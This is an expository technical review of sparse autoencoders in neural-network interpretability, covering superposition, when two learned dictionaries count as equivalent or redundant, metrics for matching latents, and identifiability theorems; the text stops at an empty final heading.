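# Redundancy and equivalence among learned features in neural network interpretability

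## Features, sparse dictionaries and what it means for two of them to be equivalent

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers usually start by dividing the network's internal activity into parts they can study one at a time. Since 2023, a common tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that learns a long list of recurring components from the larger network's activity. Researchers call this list a dictionary and hope that each entry corresponds to a feature, a property of the input that the larger network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog".

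Two dictionaries trained on the same network can contain different entries, and a single dictionary can contain several entries for what looks like one concept. Researchers therefore ask when two dictionaries are equivalent, meaning that they give the same description of a network, and when an entry is redundant, meaning that it adds nothing to the description. Both questions affect how much weight a finding deserves. For example, a researcher who finds an entry for deception in one dictionary wants to know whether it reflects the network or only that training run.

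### Neurons, directions and superposition

A network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. A language model produces one vector at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). Geometrically, the vector is an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron, a unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it.

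Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the task as finding how to carve a network "at its joints". Neurons were the obvious units to start with, and much early work studied them one by one. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give the example of a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. According to Sharkey and colleagues, attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, have the same problem.

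The case against neurons as the units of analysis is less settled than it was. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports neurons that perfectly or almost perfectly separate one language from the others on a multilingual antonym task, including several for Arabic alone, although no single neuron controlled the output language. Most work on dictionaries still assumes that the meaningful units are directions in activation space, which may or may not line up with neurons.

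That view is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each feature has its own direction, and that an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ is approximately a sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on the current input and $\mathbf{w}_i$ is its direction. The activations have to be linear in the feature values, but each feature can be a complicated function of the text. Well-known evidence for this linearity comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

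The term "feature" is harder to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which seems wrong because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second requires a feature to be a concept that people understand, which excludes anything a network has discovered that people have not. They tentatively chose the third, which defines features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that it is slightly circular. No later definition has settled the question, which is partly why it is hard to decide whether two dictionaries contain "the same features".

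According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore represent many more than $n$ features, though with some interference, because an active feature adds a small false signal to readouts along overlapping directions. This interference matters little when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together.

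Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension, where one raises the activation and the other lowers it. A positive activation means the first feature is present, and a negative activation means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens on one input in 400 if each occurs independently on 5 percent of inputs. The readout has to be nonlinear, because the best purely linear one captures half the variance of each feature, however rare the features become.

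Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They gave a tiny network five features of differing importance to store in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon. They warned that it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, still presents superposition in large models as a hypothesis.

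Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a layer uses superposition. If a layer has two neurons and two features, one per neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so each feature still has its own dimension. Bricken and colleagues describe another way that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. In their example, four mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token, and the network has one on-off neuron. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

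### The sparse autoencoder

If both hypotheses hold, an activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, and the problem is to recover the stock from many such sums. Mathematicians call this sparse dictionary learning. An SAE is a cheap approximate method for it, and consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

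The encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds an offset and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. This gives $N$ numbers $f_i$, where $N$ is the size of the dictionary and is usually much larger than the number of dimensions in the activation vector. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each scaled by $f_i$. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses "latent" for one unit of the dictionary, with its activation value $f_i$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and "feature" for a property of the data. Many papers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that each latent corresponds to a property of the data, though this is disputed.

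Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$L = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The squared difference measures how badly the SAE has rebuilt the vector, $S$ penalises the use of many latents at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The main variants differ in how they keep most latents at zero:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and adds an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the activation values, which drives weak activations to zero and also shrinks the ones that remain.
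- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values on each input and sets all others to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets anything below the threshold to zero, and penalises the number of active latents instead of their sum.

Two figures summarise the result. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, and explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. For the largest dictionary,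 300 latents is less than a thousandth of a percent of the total.

The similarity between the formulas for the SAE and the linear representation hypothesis can be misleading. The directions $\mathbf{w}_i$ are part of a claim about the network that may be false, whereas training an SAE produces a set of directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ that make the training loss small, whether or not that claim is true. Researchers also choose the number of latents, so it does not measure how many features the network has. Templeton and colleagues, for example, trained dictionaries of three different sizes on the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Shi and colleagues repeat a caution from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, that 30 million latents would not establish the existence of 30 million features.

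The sparsity term can also cause a dictionary's latents to differ from the network's features. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents six features, three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have one latent for each feature and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for every combination of colour and shape, and use only one at a time. Suppose that "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1 and are both present at strength 1. The L1 penalty is 2 when both latents are used, but $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, when a single "blue square" latent of length 1 gives the same perfect reconstruction. The penalty is therefore lower for the larger dictionary, even though it does not contain the network's six features.

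A latent is a single direction with a single strength, but some features may need more than one dimension. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week as a circle in a two-dimensional plane. An SAE has to describe such a circle with several separate latents. In a July 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers split the linear view into two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave in a mathematically linear way. They thought most interpretability work could adapt if features turned out to have more dimensions, but that it would have to start again if features did not behave linearly.

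### The hope of a complete list

The early aim was to find every feature in a model. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 of being able to "identify and enumerate over all features". They wanted this for safety, because showing that a model will never deliberately deceive requires ruling out mechanisms that nobody has thought to look for. A complete list of the model's basic units would allow statements about all of them at once. In October 2023, Anthropic's announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity* described the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models as "engineering rather than science".

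The research behind the announcement was more cautious. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact, though they thought the recurrence of similar latents across different models favoured the first view. Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues said that their set of 34 million latents was incomplete.

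Leask and colleagues define a canonical set of units as one that is unique (it has no alternative versions), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones). Each property can fail separately. Low overlap between retrained dictionaries is evidence against uniqueness. Feature splitting, in which several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller one, is evidence against atomicity. Any such test requires first deciding when two latents, or two dictionaries, count as the same.

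### Four grades of equivalence

The strictest grade in common use asks for the same directions up to order and scale. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that argues for consistency as a standard measure of SAE quality, call it strong feature consistency. Two dictionaries of equal size satisfy it if there is a way to pair up all their latents so that in every pair

$$\mathbf{d}_i = \lambda_i\,\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}, \qquad \lambda_i \neq 0$$

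where $\pi$ is the reordering and $\lambda_i$ a scaling factor. Order is irrelevant because the numbering of latents is an accident of training. Scale is irrelevant because doubling a direction and halving its activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The definition also allows a negative $\lambda_i$, so it treats opposite directions as the same. For SAEs whose activations are never negative this is generous, since two latents with opposite directions push the reconstruction opposite ways.

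Latents with the same direction can still differ in their activations. On a given input, a latent adds $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$, and two dictionaries with identical decoders could have encoders that activate the latents on different inputs. In practice, latents with similar directions tend to have similar activations. Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries trained on GPT-2 Small, with 768 and 1,536 latents, and found that for pairs with a direction similarity above 0.5, direction similarity accounted for 87 percent of the variation in activation similarity. Below 0.5, direction similarity predicts activation similarity less well.

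A looser grade of equivalence requires only that two sets of latents span the same subspace. If two dictionaries each cover the same plane with two latents, but one pair is rotated 45 degrees from the other, no direction recurs, yet both pairs can describe anything in the plane. This may be the right standard for a feature such as the circle of weekdays, because a circle does not single out any pair of axes. Subspace equivalence has to be applied to small groups of latents, because a dictionary with more latents than dimensions normally spans the whole space, which would make any two such dictionaries trivially equivalent.

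Two latents or two dictionaries are functionally equivalent if they have the same effect on the network, regardless of their geometry. Researchers can test this by replacing an activation vector with its reconstruction and measuring how much the network's predictions suffer, or by changing one latent and observing the output. When the replacement test is applied to whole dictionaries, it gives only weak evidence that their latents agree, because any two dictionaries that reconstruct the activations perfectly leave the network's behaviour unchanged, whatever latents they contain. Shi and colleagues report that when Braun and colleagues trained dictionaries to preserve the network's output instead of its activations, different random starts produced different latents. Interventions on single latents or small groups are more informative but require more computation.

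The last grade of equivalence is having the same verbal explanation. A language model, or less often a person, reads the passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description of the latent. Two latents count as equivalent if their descriptions mean the same thing. This grade is the closest to what users of a dictionary care about, but it is also the easiest to satisfy by accident, since "scientific text" could describe many latents that are active on different sentences and have different effects.

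Song and colleagues tested how closely similarity in latents' directions tracks similarity in their descriptions. They paired latents from two TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and had a language model rate the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.71 for pairs with a directional similarity between 0.07 and 0.11, 4.12 for those between 0.34 and 0.58, and 8.28 for those from 0.58 upwards. The link is clear, although each average comes from only 20 pairs. The top band is wide and holds 83 percent of all pairs, so the test cannot show where between 0.58 and 1 two latents begin to mean the same thing.

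### Matching latents and scoring the match

Most comparisons in the literature use the strictest grade of equivalence and measure how close two dictionaries come to it. The basic measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. There are two usual procedures for deciding which latent to compare with which.

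Nearest-neighbour matching takes each latent in one dictionary and finds the most similar latent in the other. It works for dictionaries of different sizes and is cheap. It also permits several latents to claim the same neighbour, and the result depends on the dictionary from which one starts. One-to-one matching forbids sharing. It looks for the complete pairing with the highest total similarity, which a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds exactly. A small invented case shows how the two can disagree. Dictionary A has latents A1 and A2, dictionary B has B1 and B2, and the cosines are these:

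| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Starting from A, nearest-neighbour matching pairs both latents with B1, with cosines of 0.95 and 0.90, so A looks fully reproduced. One-to-one matching must also use B2. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 totals 1.25, while the crossed pairing totals 1.30, so the algorithm selects the crossed pairing and reports cosines of 0.40 and 0.90, even though this separates A1 and B1, the closest pair in the table. Both results are valid because the methods measure different things. Nearest-neighbour matching tests whether B has something close to each latent in A, while one-to-one matching tests whether the two dictionaries line up as wholes.

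From the matched pairs, researchers compute either an average or a count. Song and colleagues propose an average, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries of $N$ latents each it is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{N}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}\|}$$

The maximum is over all one-to-one pairings, and the absolute value lets opposite directions match. The formula uses cosines between directions, not correlations between activations, despite its name, which comes from the related field of independent component analysis. A score of 1 means strong feature consistency.

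The alternative is to count the pairs whose cosine exceeds a threshold, usually 0.7. Suppose one comparison yields matched cosines of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.31, and another yields 0.75, 0.75 and 0.75. Both average 0.75, but the first has two matches above the threshold and the second has three, even though only the first contains nearly exact copies. Reporting the full distribution of cosines is safer than reporting either the average or the count, because it distinguishes a few near-perfect matches from many mediocre ones and shows how good the accepted matches are.

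The threshold of 0.7 has some empirical support but no deep justification. Leask and colleagues added latents from their 1,536-latent GPT-2 dictionary, one at a time, to their 768-latent dictionary. Latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, which suggests that they carried new information. Those above 0.7 tended to make it worse, because the enlarged dictionary then contained the same information twice. The threshold is not universal, since the same researchers set it at 0.4 for a pair of Gemma Scope dictionaries.

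A cosine threshold of 0.7 is also lenient. At that value, only 49 percent of a vector's squared length lies along its partner's direction. The two latents turned by 45 degrees within their plane would both pass, since their cosines with the originals are 0.707, even though two perpendicular pairs in a plane cannot differ by more than 45 degrees.

### Three senses of redundancy

Researchers use "redundant" for at least three situations, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

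Duplicate latents are latents in a single dictionary that have nearly the same decoder direction. They take up room that other latents could have used and inflate any count of concepts. Overlap is the extent to which latents in one dictionary have matches in another. Overlapping latents are redundant when merging the two dictionaries, but they are also good evidence that a result will survive retraining.

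A latent is removable if a researcher can delete it without loss. Duplicates are not always removable. Suppose two latents have the same direction, but one is active on English text and the other on French. Deleting either one would damage the reconstruction of text in its language, while merging them would preserve the reconstruction and lose only the distinction between the languages. A latent can also be removable without having a duplicate. About 65 percent of the latents in the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Deleting these roughly 22 million latents would not change the reconstruction of any token in that sample.

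"Without loss" also needs a defined measure, because a latent can matter for reconstructing the activations but have little effect on the network's output. Shi and colleagues describe a case, found by Braun and colleagues, in which an ordinary SAE had 593 latents in the neighbourhood of one direction along which the activations varied a great deal. When the researchers replaced the activity along that direction with activity from other inputs, everywhere except at the first token, the network's output barely changed. An SAE trained to preserve the output as well as later activations had two latents in the same neighbourhood.

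## Mathematical results on when only one dictionary fits

Whether two training runs should find the same latents is partly a mathematical question. A dictionary is identifiable if no other dictionary fits the data, apart from reordered or rescaled versions of it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that if activations are sparse sums of feature directions, and the features combine freely enough, no other equally economical dictionary describes the activations exactly. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that some dictionaries allow two encoders that reconstruct the data equally well but activate different latents. The two results rest on different assumptions, so they are compatible, and their relevance to a real SAE depends on which assumptions its network meets.

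### When a vector has only one sparse code

The simplest case is a dictionary with fixed directions, where the only question is whether a vector can be a sum of a few of them in more than one way. Consider three latents in a plane:

$$\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0), \qquad \mathbf{d}_2 = (0, 1), \qquad \mathbf{d}_3 = \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

If only one latent may be active, every vector the dictionary can produce lies on one of three lines, and the lines meet only at zero. Each vector therefore has a single code (the list of activation values). If two latents may be active, the code is ambiguous:

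$$(2, 1) = 2\,\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2 = \mathbf{d}_1 + \sqrt2\,\mathbf{d}_3$$

Both codes are exact and have two active latents, but only one of them includes $\mathbf{d}_2$.

The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent group of directions, meaning a group in which one direction is a combination of the others. In the example, any two directions are independent but all three are not, so the spark is 3. Codes with at most $k$ active latents are unique exactly when the spark is greater than $2k$. If two different codes of this kind give the same vector, their difference involves at most $2k$ latents and adds up to zero, so the directions of those latents are linearly dependent and the spark is at most $2k$. The spark in the example is 3, so codes are guaranteed to be unique with one active latent but not with two.

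In a space of $n$ dimensions, any $n+1$ directions are linearly dependent, so $k$ can be at most $n/2$. For 768-dimensional activations that allows 384 active latents, more than many SAEs use. But spark reflects only exact dependence. It drops to 2 if two directions are identical or exactly opposite, but two directions a hundredth of a degree apart do not affect it, even though a tiny error in the vector could then change the code a lot. Earlier work cited by Nelson and colleagues reports that trained SAEs often contain nearly opposite pairs.

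Mutual coherence, written $\mu$, is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary. A classical result guarantees unique codes if the number of active latents, $k$, is less than $(1 + 1/\mu)/2$. In the example, $\mu$ is 0.707 and the limit is 1.2, which again permits one active latent. Coherence is easy to compute but gives a pessimistic limit. With 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions, the sizes that Nelson and colleagues use, $\mu$ cannot be below about 0.033. The guarantee therefore covers at most 15 active latents, while their SAEs have 40.

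The restricted isometry property looks at small groups of directions instead of pairs. With $D$ as the matrix of decoder directions, it requires

$$(1-\delta)\,\|\mathbf{f}\|^2 \;\le\; \|D\mathbf{f}\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|\mathbf{f}\|^2$$

for every code $\mathbf{f}$ with at most a given number of active latents. A small $\delta$ means that every group of that size is nearly perpendicular. If the property holds for groups of $2k$ with $\delta$ below 1, it implies the spark condition, and it also ensures that similar vectors have similar codes. The drawback is the cost of checking it. A dictionary of 4,096 latents has more than $10^{96}$ groups of 40, so Nelson and colleagues replace the full property with an approximate one that covers only combinations found in the data.

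### A uniqueness theorem and its sample count

Unique codes do not guarantee a unique dictionary, because a different set of directions might fit the same data. Song and colleagues address this with a 2015 theorem by Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer. In their adaptation, for a dictionary of $N$ latents with at most $k$ active, there is a collection of

$$k\binom{N}{k}^2$$

codes with the following property. If two dictionaries both satisfy the spark condition, and both exactly reproduce the vectors that these codes generate, using at most $k$ latents each time, then the dictionaries are the same up to order and scale.

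For 16 latents with three active, there are 560 possible groups of three, and the formula gives $3 \times 560^2 = 940{,}800$ samples. For 16,384 latents with three active, it gives about $1.6 \times 10^{24}$. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 500 million tokens. The formula gives a number below 500 million only if one latent is active at a time, in which case it gives 268 million.

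The theorem's sample count is sufficient, but far fewer samples may be enough, so this shortfall does not show that real dictionaries are ambiguous. In a synthetic test with 16 latents, Song and colleagues recovered most of the directions from 50,000 samples, about a nineteenth of the theorem's count. The theorem also requires exact reconstruction, which is a more serious obstacle because SAEs on language models always leave some error.

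Song and colleagues nevertheless argue that TopK SAEs meet the theorem's conditions. The TopK step limits the number of active latents to $k$, and training pushes the error towards zero. For the spark condition, they rely on a "round-trip property", meaning that decoding any $k$-sparse code and then encoding the result returns the original code. If two different $k$-sparse codes decoded to the same vector, the encoder could not return both, because it gives only one output for each input. They derive the round-trip property by assuming zero error and a training set in which every possible $k$-sparse code occurs. No finite training set can meet the second assumption, because activation strengths vary continuously. Song and colleagues treat diverse data as an approximation.

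For a standard encoder, the round trip is impossible when $k$ is at least 2 and there are more latents than dimensions. Before the TopK step, the encoder computes each latent's value by taking the dot product of the input with a fixed weight vector. For latent $i$'s activation to be returned unchanged whichever latent accompanies it, its weight vector must be perpendicular to every other decoder direction but not to $\mathbf{d}_i$. If this holds for every latent, the decoder directions are linearly independent, and an $n$-dimensional space can contain at most $n$ linearly independent directions. The theorem therefore cannot explain why separately trained TopK SAEs often agree, though an approximate version might if interference between latents is small enough.

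### Encoders that miss the best code

Finding the best sparse code for a known dictionary is computationally hard, and the usual algorithms take many steps. An SAE encoder uses only one multiplication and one thresholding step. Nelson and colleagues measured how much worse this shortcut performs on artificial 768-dimensional data, generated from 4,096 known directions with 40 active at a time. They used a TopK variant that keeps the values with the largest magnitude.

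Retrained SAEs had similar dictionaries, with an average cosine of 0.935 between matched directions, but their codes were much less similar. The overlap between codes, the number of matched latents active in both divided by the number active in either, was only 0.487. It rose to 0.914 when the researchers kept the same dictionaries but replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm that chooses latents one at a time. A penalty on overlapping directions made almost no difference by itself, but an SAE that combined it with a trained five-step encoder reached 0.997.

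The remedy did not work on a real network. On activations from Pythia-160M, adding the five-step encoder reduced the reconstruction error from 0.179 to 0.148, but the overlap between codes fell from 0.526 to 0.375 and the average cosine fell from 0.858 to 0.797. Nelson and colleagues attribute these declines to optimisation difficulties. Another possible explanation is that the artificial data had a single sparse structure, while the language model's activations may not. A more flexible encoder would then have more ways to fit those activations.

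They also prove that if two SAEs reconstruct almost every input with a small error, and each satisfies the approximate isometry property, then both their dictionaries and their codes nearly agree. The difference shrinks to zero as the error does. On real activations, the error was not close to zero. The theorem also requires that, for every latent, two inputs can share that latent and no other. A "labrador" latent that is active only alongside a "dog" latent fails this requirement, because any two inputs that share "labrador" also share "dog".

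### A dictionary without an efficient rival

The theorems above compare dictionaries of the same size. Peng and colleagues allow the rival dictionary to have a different number of latents, which is closer to the situation of researchers who do not know how many features a network has.

They assume an exact form of the linear representation hypothesis, with at most $K$ of the $m$ features active on any input and no negative strengths. They also assume the lower bound of the isometry property for groups of $2K$ features, so that different codes cannot produce nearly the same vector. Finally, they require the features to be "rich", meaning that every set of $K$ features occurs together on some inputs, with strengths that vary freely enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the combinations.

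Suppose a rival dictionary with the same isometry property also reproduces every activation exactly. Peng and colleagues prove that it cannot manage with fewer than $K$ active latents per input. If it has exactly $m$ latents and at most $K$ active, it is the original dictionary in another order. If it has fewer than $m$ latents, some input requires at least $2K$ of them. (Peng and colleagues call the maximum number of active latents the "description length", a term that elsewhere usually means a number of bits.)

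The three directions in the plane give a simple example of the doubling. Suppose they are the features and only one is active at a time, so $K = 1$. A rival dictionary with only $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ can still produce every vector, but it needs two latents for any vector along $\mathbf{d}_3$. For larger $K$, the proof links each feature to the rival latents needed to rebuild its direction. If the rival always needs fewer than $2K$ latents at once, each feature can be assigned its own latent, so the rival cannot be smaller.

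A further theorem covers almost all choices of feature directions and often gives a much higher price. In a space of $n$ dimensions, a rival with $N$ latents, where $N$ is greater than $n$, needs at least

$$1 + (n-1)\,\frac{m-N}{m}$$

active latents on some input. With the 3,072-dimensional embeddings that Peng and colleagues study, a dictionary 10 percent too small would need at least 309.

Real networks violate the richness assumption most clearly. In an example from Leask and colleagues with three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of nine colour-shape combinations appears to contradict the theorem, since it uses one latent per input where the six true features use two. It can do this because each feature is either fully present or absent, so all blue squares give the same vector and a single direction can cover them. If "blue" and "square" varied in strength independently, their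 sums would fill a two-dimensional region, which no finite set of single directions could cover. The example also violates the requirement that every pair of features occur together, since nothing in it is both blue and red. Similarly, in language, a token is seldom part of both a French and a Korean sentence. Even 16,384 features have about $7 \times 10^{11}$ possible groups of three, far more than the number of tokens in a typical SAE training run.

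The theorem also does not cover dictionaries with more than $m$ latents and at least $K$ of them active. A researcher who knows neither $m$ nor $K$ cannot tell whether the theorem applies to a trained SAE.

### Undersized dictionaries and common features

Real SAEs are probably too small to hold every feature, and they reconstruct only approximately. For this case Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle, which says that a dictionary of limited size still finds the most common features. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(N)$ be the sum of these shares over all features except the $N$ most common. The dictionary recovers feature $i$, in both direction and activation, whenever

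$$p_i \ge C\,T(N)$$

where the constant $C$ does not depend on the number of features or latents.

The proof works by intersecting planes. If a dictionary reconstructs all mixtures of "blue" and "square" well, some pair of its latents must span nearly the same plane as those two features. Another pair must do the same for "blue" and "circle". The two feature planes intersect along the "blue" direction, so the latent that the two pairs share must lie close to that direction.

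The principle implies that SAEs of different sizes, or trained on different data, should share latents for common features. Peng and colleagues found many such shared latents in experiments on two embedding models, but their theorem guarantees much less. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^2$, the theorem guarantees that a dictionary of 131,072 latents will recover the 362 most common features at most, and fewer if $C$ is large. If the frequency is proportional to $1/i$, as Zipf's law describes for words, and the network has ten times as many features as the dictionary has latents, the rare features have a higher combined frequency than even the most common one, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Peng and colleagues say that the bound is not tight, since their simulated SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features.

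The conditions are also strict. Every input must have exactly $K$ active features, and the SAE must allow the same number of active latents. Real inputs presumably vary, since a comma is likely to involve fewer features than a surname, and nobody knows $K$ for a language model. Whenever one feature is active, every other feature must have some minimum chance of being inactive. This excludes features that always occur together, which no method could separate from the activations alone. It also excludes every parent-child pair, such as "dog" and "labrador".

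### Parents and children

Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for hierarchies, in which each parent feature has two children and exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. A large enough dictionary contains latents that are active on almost the same inputs as the parent and each child. The theorem does not promise the original directions, because of the following identity. If feature $j$ is active only when feature $i$ is, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

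$$g_i\,\mathbf{w}_i + g_j\,\mathbf{w}_j = (g_i + \lambda g_j)\,\mathbf{w}_i + g_j\,(\mathbf{w}_j - \lambda\,\mathbf{w}_i)$$

The right-hand side has a different child direction and different parent strengths, but each term is still non-zero on the same inputs. Suppose "dog" is $(1, 0)$ and "labrador" is $(0, 1)$. Setting $\lambda$ to 2 changes the "labrador" direction to $(-2, 1)$, which has a cosine of 0.45 with the original. A comparison with a cosine threshold of 0.7 would report a missing latent, although the two versions are active on the same inputs.

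Negative values of $\lambda$ can instead produce feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent has taken over. If "labrador" always has the same strength as "dog", setting $\lambda$ to $-1$ makes the parent's strength zero on every labrador. The "dog" latent then does not fire on labradors, and the "labrador" latent represents both features. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the child is stronger than the parent on some inputs, where the parent's strength would have to be negative. Whether their result applies to a real network therefore depends on how freely the two strengths vary in it, which is unknown.

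Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches the opposite conclusion for a different training objective. He studies dictionaries with non-negative activations and an L1 penalty, and derives conditions that every optimal one must meet. One condition applies to any two latents. If the second latent's activation is rescaled to have an average of 0 and a minimum of −1, the negative of the cosine between the two directions must lie within the range that the rescaled activation covers while the first latent is off. Perpendicular directions have a cosine of 0, so they are allowed only if the second latent sometimes reaches its average or more while the first is off. A "labrador" latent is never active without "dog", so its rescaled activation stays at −1 while "dog" is off. The only cosine allowed is then 1, which would make the two latents identical. An optimal dictionary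 of this kind, whatever its size, therefore never contains separate "dog" and "labrador" latents in which "labrador" is active only when "dog" is.

The two results differ mainly because of the penalty. The L1 penalty is lower for one latent pointing along the sum of "dog" and "labrador" than for two separate latents, as with the "blue square" latent. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active latents but do not penalize their strength, so merging has no advantage unless the limit is too low.

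The available measurements fit this explanation. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents from an L1-trained SAE on GPT-2 Small and found no violations of his condition on the SAE's own training data, whereas Peng and colleagues counted 114,762 parent-child pairs in a TopK dictionary. The two studies also used different networks and different criteria for a pair, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and he assumes an encoder that always finds the best code.

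### Training that stops at the wrong dictionary

Training can fail to find the right dictionary even when the objective favours it. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two orthogonal features that never occur together and two latents, only one of which may be active at a time. Suppose the first latent responds equally to both features and has decoder direction $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, while the second latent is dead. Both features then produce the same reconstruction, halfway between them, with a total loss of 1. Adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower the loss. No setting of a single live latent brings it below 1, so it can fall only if the dead latent is revived.

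Tang and colleagues call such a point a spurious partial minimum and prove that many exist. If some encoder can divide the features among latents so that at least one latent responds to several features, then there is a partial minimum with the same pattern and a positive loss. They also show that hierarchies make absorption patterns of this type possible. These proofs do not establish how often training ends at such a point, and it may be possible to escape some of the points by changing the encoder and decoder together. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, restarting dead latents during training lowered the final loss, which is consistent with the theory but does not show that partial minima were the cause.

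Tang and colleagues show that a dictionary with more latents than features can have zero loss without recovering any true feature. For example, suppose the features are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, with non-negative strengths, and the dictionary has three latents along $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. It can reconstruct every mixture of the two features exactly with at most two active latents, yet every latent is at least 45 degrees from both feature directions. This does not contradict the uniqueness theorems, because the dictionary has more latents than there are features and fails the spark condition. If only one latent could be active at a time, this dictionary could not reconstruct a feature that occurs alone.

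The results of Tang and colleagues rely on extreme sparsity. They replace the true loss with a sum over features that occur alone, and the error is at most $C\,(n_f\,q)^2$, where $n_f$ is the number of features, $q$ is the largest probability that any one feature is active, and $C$ is the largest squared reconstruction error. The product $n_f\,q$ is at least the average number of features active at once. It has to be well below 1 for the bound to be informative, which means that most activation vectors contain no features. Language models are unlikely to come close to this sparsity. Even their own benchmark, with 1,000 features that are each active 1 percent of the time, has an average of ten active at once.

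### Activations that are not sparse sums

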